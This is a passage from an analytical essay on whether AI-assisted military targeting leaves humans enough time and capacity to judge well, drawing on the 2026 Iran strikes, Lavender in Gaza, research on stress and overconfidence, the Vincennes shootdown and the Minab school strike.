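The mechanism is plausible, but Hill and Gerras give no measure of how often overloaded staffs take such shortcuts or how much harm results. They also say little about staffing. Help is hard to find once everyone is overloaded, but a headquarters can train extra reviewers before a war begins. The factory comparison partly weakens their argument, because they write as if the battlefield sets the pace, while the factory's pace was set by a supervisor who could have slowed the belt.

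### The tempo of the Iran war

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the best-documented recent case of high tempo. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day (Defense One, *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers*, 2026). That is at least one every 86 seconds on average. On 25 March, in the fourth week, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the total had passed 10,000 (Iran International, *US hit over 10,000 targets in Iran, CENTCOM commander says*, 2026). Israel struck thousands more.

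The first day was exceptional. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), reissued during the war, counted about 6,000 targets after 13 days, an average of some 460 a day. The 28 March edition counted more than 11,000 and the 6 April edition more than 13,000, which brought the average down to roughly 380 and then 340 a day. At least for strikes, AI did not produce a continually rising tempo.

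According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said that people would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI tools had let work that once took hours or even days be done in seconds. If that is accurate, the campaign resembled the first calculation above, in which nearly everything speeds up except the decision.

We cannot tell from the strike totals whether people had time to decide well. One person spending 20 seconds on each of the first day's 1,000 targets could have reviewed them all in under six hours. At five minutes each, the review would have taken eleven people working eight-hour shifts, and at two hours each, 250 people. A large headquarters could manage any of these. Staff may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war began. However, reviewers also see recommendations that never become strikes, and the totals include errors such as the attack on the school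 in Minab.

The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the number of targets, and AI is reducing the number of reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how, before the war, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If Maven sent those twenty people the 1,000 recommendations an hour that officials say it can generate, and they did nothing but review them, each recommendation would get 72 seconds. Nobody has shown that any unit works at that rate, but the figure suggests what could happen if a military combined the larger output with the smaller staff.

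### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most widely repeated claim about rushed review concerns Israel's use of several AI systems to find targets in Gaza. These included Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which proposed sites to bomb, and Lavender, which scored people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, quoted intelligence officers who had used the system. One said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing as a human beyond a stamp of approval. Another said that the targets never ended and that 36,000 more were waiting.

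The magazine also cited a book published in 2021, before the war, by an Israeli officer whom it identified as the commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200. The book described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposed overcoming it with a machine that would generate thousands of targets in wartime.

The Israel Defense Forces deny the account. They told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. They also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that a strike would be lawful (The Washington Times, 2024).

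Dwoskin (2024) later investigated the systems for the Washington Post in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of her account, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds those that pass to the list of approved targets. Kahn and colleagues cite her work in judging that the claim about reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept before a strike.

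This weakens the claim but does not refute it, because two stages of vetting can still be quick, and the summary of Dwoskin's report does not give the length of either stage. The report also revealed that senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the competing accounts unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. It is reasonable to believe that some officers spent about 20 seconds on some targets during part of the war, but unsafe to assume that this was the general practice.

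Even if the officer's account is accurate, the number of targets alone does not explain why his reviews were so short. Reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. At five minutes each, it would take five hours, which one person can do in a day. However, the officer may have had other duties, and others may have examined the same targets at another stage.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), which draws on the same investigation, states that the 20 seconds served only to confirm that the person was male. The investigation also reported that the system wrongly marked people in about 10 percent of cases. Checking someone's sex cannot catch a man whom the software has mistaken for a militant, however long the check lasts.

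### Inherent and induced scarcity

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time scarcity in decision-making. Scarcity is *inherent* when the situation imposes it. A nuclear missile, for instance, typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Scarcity is *induced* when superiors expect people to work at the machine's pace. Their example is Gaza, where Israeli sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced.

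One test of whether a shortage of time is inherent or induced is what would happen if the reviewer took another hour. It is inherent if the missile would land or the launcher would fire, and induced if the only effect would be fewer strikes that day. CENTCOM's lists of what it struck in Iran include headquarters buildings, intelligence sites and ballistic missile sites. Buildings cannot move, so a reviewer could often have taken longer without losing the target. With mobile launchers, a delay could lose the target. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) recounts that the war became a contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war".

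Induced scarcity can still have a good military reason. Commanders may want to destroy air defences before the enemy can react, or to strike many headquarters at once while surprise lasts. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, told the Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war will be and the fewer people will die. If he is right, slower review also leads to deaths. But his claim is empirical, so commanders who rely on it should be able to show that the extra speed saves more lives than are lost through the extra errors.

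Competition makes it harder to tell a chosen pace from a forced one. Hill and Gerras's follow-up podcast at War Room includes a blunt version of the argument: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." On this view, if a rival automates, the other side has to speed up too.

The best evidence that AI shortens the time for a decision comes from computer security. *The Cipher Brief* cites an industry tracker that measures the average time from the public disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack on it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's forecast was that it would fall below one hour by the end of 2026. Defenders cannot choose that pace, and the article argues that human review of each proposed repair may ensure that they lose.

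The arithmetic only partly supports that argument. If attackers need a day, a ten-minute review takes up less than 1 percent of that time, so the reviewer is hardly the main obstacle. If they need an hour, it takes up 17 percent. Queues are the greater danger, because when AI tools propose hundreds of repairs at once, each repair can wait far longer than its own review takes. The article limits its case to particular settings and distinguishes repairs to an isolated computer system, which people can often reverse, from lethal strikes, which they cannot.

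Hill and Gerras's argument is strongest when review time is inherently scarce and many cases arrive together. If a ship's crew has two minutes to deal with thirty incoming missiles, one person approving each shot has four seconds per missile. More reviewers would help little, because they would have to coordinate their shots in the same two minutes. When commanders create the scarcity, the bottleneck is a weak reason for removing the person, because the commanders can relieve it by adding reviewers, lowering the number of targets they expect or accepting longer delays.

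### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to think

Supporters of military AI often argue the opposite, that faster analysis leaves people more of the decision window for judgement. Suppose leaders have 25 minutes and analysing a warning takes 12, which leaves 13 for judgement. If AI does the analysis in one minute, they have 24. Israeli experience suggests that savings of this size are possible. A former military leader told the Washington Post that image recognition had cut a week of searching satellite pictures to 30 minutes.

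Amoroso and colleagues answer that people must spend some of the saved time checking the machine. They give three reasons. A system with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong in the case at hand. It can make mistakes that a person would never make, including ones that an enemy deliberately provokes. And it may be unable to show why it reached its conclusion. In the example, five minutes of extra checking would leave the leaders 19 minutes, still more than they had without AI, but 15 minutes of it would leave them nine, which is less.

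The objection is sound in principle, but Amoroso and colleagues don't report measuring how long such checks take. Staff also had to check human analysis, so only the additional checking should be subtracted from the time AI saves. Staff can do some of it while leaders discuss their options.

According to *The Cipher Brief*, human reviewers lose much of their value if they don't repeat the machine's work, but repeating it removes much of the reason to use the machine. Checking a conclusion is often quicker than producing it, however. An analyst might need days to find a hidden missile site in satellite images but only minutes to see that a proposed site is a grain store. The article says reviewers catch obvious errors like this but are unlikely to be able to verify conclusions based on more intercepted messages, images and movement data than anyone could read in the time available.

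Software that selects too much can also add to the work. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon as a code for a bomb, and an internal Israeli audit found that the system could not tell coded conversations from talk about fruit. The volume of intercepts sometimes overwhelmed Unit 8200's analysts. In the queue model, a poor filter raises *a* without helping the reviewer.

When AI saves time, commanders decide how to use it. AI saved 49.5 minutes of the 60-minute cycle. A commander could either keep the old pace of one target an hour and give the officer almost the whole hour to decide, or keep the decision at 10 minutes and have the officer clear nearly six targets an hour. The Israeli sources describe the second choice, and the 18th Airborne Corps used the time it saved to do the work with far fewer people.

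## How individuals judge under stress and uncertainty

Extra time helps only if the person deciding can use it well. The third premise of the argument for automation, that human capacity is fixed, rests on an idea Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, developed in the 1950s. Simon argued that nobody has the information, attention or computing power to compare all the options and pick the best, as economists then assumed a rational person does. He called the more modest reasoning people can manage *bounded rationality*. People look through options until they find one that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*.

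Satisficing, or choosing the first option that seems good enough, is often sensible because a longer search may take more time and effort than a slightly better option is worth. But the outcome then depends on which options come to mind first and when people feel they have seen enough, and stress and haste affect both.

### Four limits

*Working memory* holds the few pieces of information a person is using at a given moment. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed decades of experiments in 2001 and put its capacity at about four items when people cannot group or rehearse them. Attention is also limited, and people concentrating on one task can miss things unrelated to it. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and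 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. An analyst searching drone video for missile launchers could miss a school bus in the same way.

Stress narrows attention further. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that people under strain use fewer cues and drop the peripheral ones first. This can help by removing distractions, but under greater strain people also lose cues that matter. In 1987, Giora Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer while some of them expected electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, although they had no time limit. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people with less time to choose between gambles worked faster and looked at less information, and that under severe time pressure they switched to simpler rules.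 A simple rule can be the better choice in that situation, since a careful comparison may give a worse result if time runs out halfway through.

People also hold on to their first interpretation. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information to what they already believe and to whatever is on their minds at the time. He did not consider this irrational in itself, because ambiguous evidence is hard to interpret without prior beliefs. The danger is that people settle on an interpretation too early and then read each new report as confirmation. Jervis also argued that leaders tend to see a rival's actions as more coordinated than they are.

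Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter had shown a similar effect in 1964 with blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. People who started watching when the blur was worst took longer to recognise the picture, apparently because they had to give up wrong guesses first. An initial number can influence later estimates in the same way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives an example based on measured effects, in which one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the price, their answers can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two starting numbers.

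Fatigue slows reactions and causes brief lapses in which a person does not respond at all. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that after 17 hours awake, people did as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in many countries. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues found that two weeks of six hours' sleep or less a night could impair people as much as one or two nights without sleep, and that they hardly noticed the impairment. These studies used simple tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how tiredness affects a judgement of an enemy's intentions. The experiments on stress and fatigue also put no one in mortal danger, which makes them better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in war.

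### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

Leaders usually have to act on their advisers' confidence as well as their conclusions, so it matters whether that confidence is well calibrated. Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is the largest public test of calibration among security officials. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected 63,130 assessments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Participation exceeded 90 percent in most groups, so the sample is not limited to people who enjoy such tests.

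Each participant estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most concerned present facts that Friedman could check at once, and some were forecasts that he scored later. To measure calibration, he sorted the answers by stated probability and counted how many statements at each level were true. If a group of participants is well calibrated, 30 percent of the statements they rate at 30 percent are true.

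The officials were far too confident. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This overconfidence appeared in all nineteen groups, among soldiers and civilians, and among Americans and non-Americans. It was about as strong among 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys.

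Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.250. This does not mean that they knew nothing, since the statements they rated as more likely were in fact true more often. They lost the benefit of that knowledge by being too sure. The statements rated at 90 percent illustrate the cost. With 57 percent of them true, the average score on them is 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.354. Had the officials answered 57 percent instead, they would have scored about 0.245 with the same knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of participants would have improved their scores by being less certain on every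 question.

The errors also leaned towards believing false claims. To check that the wording did not cause this, Friedman asked some participants for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. Apparently people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, which is worrying when they have to judge whether an attack is under way.

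A brief training exercise helped somewhat. At the start of the survey, a random subset of participants spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged a score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it. The trained officials still did worse than someone who always answers 50 percent, but the training closed about two-fifths of that gap. Friedman attributes 91 percent of the gain to greater caution, so the training did little to help participants tell true statements from false ones. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

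The study measures quick intuitions about survey questions, and Friedman does not treat them as real decisions. Survey questions may also be harder than the ones officials usually face, and overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. More careful judgments can be underconfident, as David Mandel and Alan Barnes found when they examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Training analysts like these to be more cautious would make their forecasts worse. But a person with four minutes to decide has little to rely on but intuition, so Friedman's study is most relevant to the decisions that concern advocates of automation.

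### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, reached a much more favourable view of quick judgement. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, expecting to find that they compared two options before acting. Usually the commanders considered only one. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, and a course of action came to mind. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not make it work. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*. It is a form of satisficing, but it works because an experienced commander's first idea is usually a good one.

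Simon explained such intuition as recognizing patterns stored in memory. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can similarly spot a dangerous infection before blood tests reveal it. At first they could not explain how, but careful interviews identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

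When Klein compared evidence with Daniel Kahneman, the two found that they mostly agreed, although Klein's view seems to contradict Kahneman's work. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback is accurate only if the task is predictable.

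Confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it is sound. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky guess or a mental shortcut, because they all feel the same. They also found that a professional's skill at one task does not carry over to the next, and they warn that in some environments people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one example, an early twentieth-century doctor correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

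Targeting only partly meets the two conditions. Recognising a launcher in a photograph is a fairly regular task, and an interpreter can often learn later whether the identification was correct. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. Judging whether a man belongs to a militant group is closer to the analysts' work. The feedback may also mislead, since footage of a destroyed house shows that the bomb hit it but not whether the right person was inside. If staff then recorded everyone killed there as a militant, each strike would seem to confirm their judgement, much as the patients did for the doctor.

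The most important judgment in a nuclear crisis is whether an adversary is about to attack, but leaders have had neither the repeated experience nor the prompt feedback they would need to learn to make it well. Political expertise offers little reassurance, because Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Warning officers regularly see test signals, satellite launches and equipment faults, so they may learn to recognize when a sensor is malfunctioning. One correct call, such as Stanislav Petrov's rejection of a false missile warning in 1983, cannot establish how reliable that skill is, and the skill doesn't help officers judge whether an adversary intends to strike.

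Air defence falls between the two. Aircraft obey physics and airliners mostly follow schedules, so the cues are fairly regular, and crews can rehearse thousands of interceptions. Kahneman and Klein name warfare, along with poker, as an activity that is uncertain but regular enough for skill to develop. Their view is reasonable for actions a unit has practised realistically. But real attacks are rare, and an exercise may teach crews to rely on cues that are missing in a real attack.

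### The Vincennes

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 is the best-documented case of judgement under stress and uncertainty, and it led the US Navy to start a research programme on the subject. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's testimony with recordings of what the ship's Aegis combat system had measured and what each operator's console had displayed.

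The cruiser was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The table gives the time since the ship's radar detected the aircraft.

| Time | Distance | What the aircraft was doing | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 47 nautical miles | Climbing through 900 feet | Radar detects it |
| About 3 min | Under 40 | Climbing | Operators report an F-14 fighter. A gun jams, and the ship turns hard at 30 knots, throwing books and equipment to the floor |
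| About 4 min | 28 | Climbing | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| About 5 min | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 6 min 45 s | About 15 | Climbing | Altitude reports are correct up to this point. Soon afterwards an operator reports a descent |
| 7 min 5 s | About 9 | Climbing above 13,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
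| 7 min 43 s | 8 | Climbing through 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The crew had seven minutes. Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly four of them, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than one minute to decide. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and Rogers wanted to fire before it came much nearer than ten miles, by which point an Iranian fighter could already have launched a missile at him.

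The four large screens in front of the senior officers could not display the altitude in real time. It appeared as a number on the small readout at each console, and the readouts showed a steady climb. The operator who reported the descent had a readout in front of him, as did the officer advising Rogers on air defence, who passed the report on without checking. That officer testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats, which he considered the greater danger, and depended on what he heard.

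The misidentification began earlier. Military and civil aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. The airliner was sending a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use. But one operator's device registered, once or possibly twice, a military Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's main radar system never recorded that code. The investigators thought it may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his device set to the airfield's distance and the weather was carrying signals unusually far. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

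The U.S. Department of Defense investigation contradicts some recent papers, which say that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and so imply that people overruled a machine that was right. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that people still had to make that judgement. A standing order classed every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator then entered this one into the system as an F-14. Aegis correctly measured the climb, the position and the Mode III code. Together they fitted an airliner on a normal flight, but a person had to draw that conclusion, and the code alone could not settle it because Iranian military aircraft had used the same type of code. The mistaken version may have grown out of early press coverage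 such as Time's *blaming men not machines*, which reported that the crew had misread accurate radar data, not that Aegis had identified the aircraft.

The crew's expectations help explain why they kept identifying the airliner as an F-14. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner had left 27 minutes late and was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, though well inside it. Of the 150 challenges US ships in the area had issued to aircraft over the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Even Crowe, reviewing the case weeks later, wrote that the flight "logically appeared" to be connected with the gunboat battle. Jervis described this tendency to see one plan behind separate events.

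Practice had not prepared the crew for this choice either. In an exercise in May, they had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, but mainly by using an encrypted code that only friendly military aircraft send. Neither an Iranian airliner nor an Iranian fighter would send that code, so the crew could not use it to tell them apart.

Fogarty's team called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a situation may reject or misperceive information that does not fit it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews after the event, and nobody had measured the crew's stress or fatigue. The mix-up over track numbers, if it happened, could also explain some of the reports of a descent without any misperception. Crist thought the last, mistaken report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that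 it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack.

Both nevertheless judged that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. They were senior officers assessing their own forces, so the tapes deserve more weight than their verdict on blame. Even if Rogers's decision was reasonable, the ship's decision-making was unreliable, because the crew had evidence on their consoles that the aircraft was not descending and did not use it. Some of the pressure also came from choices made aboard the ship. The Vincennes had closed on the gunboats at high speed after they fired on its helicopter, and it entered Iranian waters during the fight.

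False beliefs about the plane persisted after the pressure had passed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that the ship's report after the engagement contradicted its tapes, and that Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor.

### What AI support could ease

The Vincennes crew largely needed information to be presented better. Crowe recommended exploring ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which does not require AI. The Pentagon announced changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. AI could also monitor the voice circuits, warn when a spoken report of a descent contradicts the recorded altitude, and match a late departure to the airline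 schedule. Such help would reduce demands on attention and working memory, but only if the warnings reached someone. The Vincennes' internal circuit was so crowded that the crew struggled to pass on information, and another alarm might have gone unheard.

Software could also make people less likely to fix on one explanation. Friedman advises analysts to spread their probabilities over several hypotheses rather than assess one, and a display could show "airliner" and "fighter" side by side with the evidence for each. But a system that showed only its top-ranked answer would make people more likely to fix on it. If such a system had accepted the stray military code, it would have repeated the crew's mistake, and its label would have been harder to challenge because people tend to follow a machine's advice.

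AI can take over the night watch on a quiet radar screen, and its monitoring does not lapse from fatigue after 17 hours. This helps the people it relieves only if their commanders let them use the time to sleep.

AI could reduce overconfidence or make it worse. Friedman's feedback took about twenty minutes to prepare for each group, and software can automate it. But in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, warns that AI tools often present their answers with too much confidence and that inexperienced users are the most likely to believe them. In a simulated nuclear crisis, she saw players put too much faith in a new cyber weapon even though the rules stated that its effects were uncertain. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it. That game was about cyber weapons, and the AI experiments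 she cites involved young teachers and inexperienced investors, so her warning about commanders is a reasonable extrapolation.

AI support cannot make an unpredictable situation predictable. Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical rules often beat human judgement where cues are weak, because the rules use those cues consistently. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology, the rules did better in 63 and worse in eight. But building such a rule requires many similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. Recorded flights can meet some of these requirements for air defence, but nuclear crises provide no equivalent data. If a model puts the probability of an attack at 90 percent, nobody can check that figure the way Friedman checked the officials' figures.

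## How organisations filter and lose information

A leader who judges well can still decide wrongly if staff leave out a crucial fact. Presidents and generals mostly see summaries of summaries. Collectors gather reports, analysts choose which ones to write up, and senior staff choose which of those to pass on. This filtering is necessary because no commander can read everything, but at every stage people may discard something important or let an earlier mistake through. The fourth premise of the argument for automation is that organisations do not make up for the limits of individuals. Several scholars documented the problem in governments long before militaries used AI.

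### Routines and delays

The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that analysts misread a government when they treat it as one person choosing the best move. A government is a collection of organisations, and the people in each follow standing procedures that determine what they look for, what they write down and whom they tell.

Allison's case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On 12 September, an American agent in Cuba saw what looked like part of a Soviet strategic missile. His report took nine days to reach CIA headquarters, which was about normal. It arrived two days after the heads of US intelligence had concluded, without it, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles on the island.

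Routines also fix the categories people use in reports. President Kennedy wanted to know whether an air strike could destroy all the Soviet missiles in Cuba. In Allison's account, the Air Force could not promise this, partly because its reference material classed the missiles as "mobile". Planners therefore assumed that the Soviets might move some before the bombers arrived, although moving them took days.

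David Welch re-examined the Cuban missile crisis in 1992 and found that routines had constrained the leaders less than Allison supposed in his book. But leaders can override only the routines they know about. Kennedy followed the naval blockade closely, whereas no president checks how a database classifies one building among thousands.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian, asked in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that was reading Japan's diplomatic code. She called evidence of a real danger a *signal* and the irrelevant or misleading information around it *noise*. In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out of the noise at the time. In September, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor by zone. US translators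 had the message by 9 October. Japan was collecting information on shipping at many ports, so the message stood out less then than it does in hindsight, and nobody passed it to the commanders in Hawaii.

Even the warnings that reached Hawaii could be misread. After Washington warned of possible war on 27 November, General Walter Short, the Army commander there, prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy targets from the air. He told Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there pointed out that this was not enough. On the morning of the attack, a radar crew reported a large formation of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

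David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, objected in 1991 that Wohlstetter had overstated the signals. No message that the Americans had decoded mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, because Japan had kept the plan out of its diplomatic traffic. If Kahn is right, the main problem was missing information, and better sorting would have helped less than Wohlstetter implied. How much AI can help in a given case depends on which problem is present, because software that searches and merges reports can only find evidence that someone has already collected.

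### Groups that agree too soon

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that close-knit groups, such as a leader's advisers, often fail to catch their members' mistakes. Members value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives, keep their doubts to themselves and press dissenters to do the same. His best-known example is Kennedy's approval of the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who opposed the plan in private memos, said little against it in the meetings and later regretted his silence.

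Irving Janis's theory of groupthink became more famous than its evidence warrants. Experiments have given it only mixed support. In 1998, Roderick Kramer used records released after Janis wrote to argue that Kennedy's political calculations explain the Bay of Pigs decision better than any wish for harmony among his advisers.

There is stronger evidence that groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of that candidate's merits, most groups chose someone else, although together they still had all the facts. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with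 divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than fully informed groups.

Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested more directly whether groups correct the biases of their members. Their study, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, appeared in the journal International Organization in 2022. It covered three tendencies that can push foreign policy towards conflict:

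- *Reactive devaluation* is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
- *Intentionality bias* is assuming that a harmful act was deliberate.
- *Risk seeking in losses* is gambling to avoid a certain loss when one would not gamble for an equivalent gain.

Three large experiments compared people deciding alone with people deciding in groups. Some groups had a leader who made the final choice, and others decided as equals. The groups were just as biased as the individuals, with no significant reduction in bias under either structure. Diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones.

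A little arithmetic shows why the result is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that everyone's estimate contains a shared bias *B* and a personal error with standard deviation *σ*, and that the personal errors are independent. If *n* people average their estimates, the mean squared error is

*B*² + *σ*²/*n*

Averaging reduces advisers' individual errors but leaves their shared bias unchanged. If advisers all tend to put the chance of an attack 20 percentage points too high, and their individual errors also have a standard deviation of 20 points, one adviser is typically wrong by about 28 points. The average of five advisers' estimates is typically wrong by about 22 points, and the average of a hundred by about 20. Discussion could do better than averaging if one member noticed the shared bias and persuaded the rest, but in these experiments that did not happen often enough to matter.

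The participants were members of the public, not officials with staffs, and the experiments covered three biases of judgement. The experiments did not test whether an organisation can find a factual error in its own files, the kind of error that led to the strike on a school in Minab.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that many small failures, rather than a single disastrous decision, had led to the strike.

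The error began with US databases that still listed the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The land had once belonged to an IRGC naval compound, but satellite images showed that the site had changed. Amnesty International's analysis, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's review of commercial images found that walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

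At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged a note about them. The system that held the note was not connected to the main database used for targeting, so the note did not change the label. The case resembles that of the agent's report from Cuba, although that report eventually arrived.

The label then went into a hurried planning process. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the officials said this order left less time to settle the targets. According to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. They entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with the others, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed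 targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

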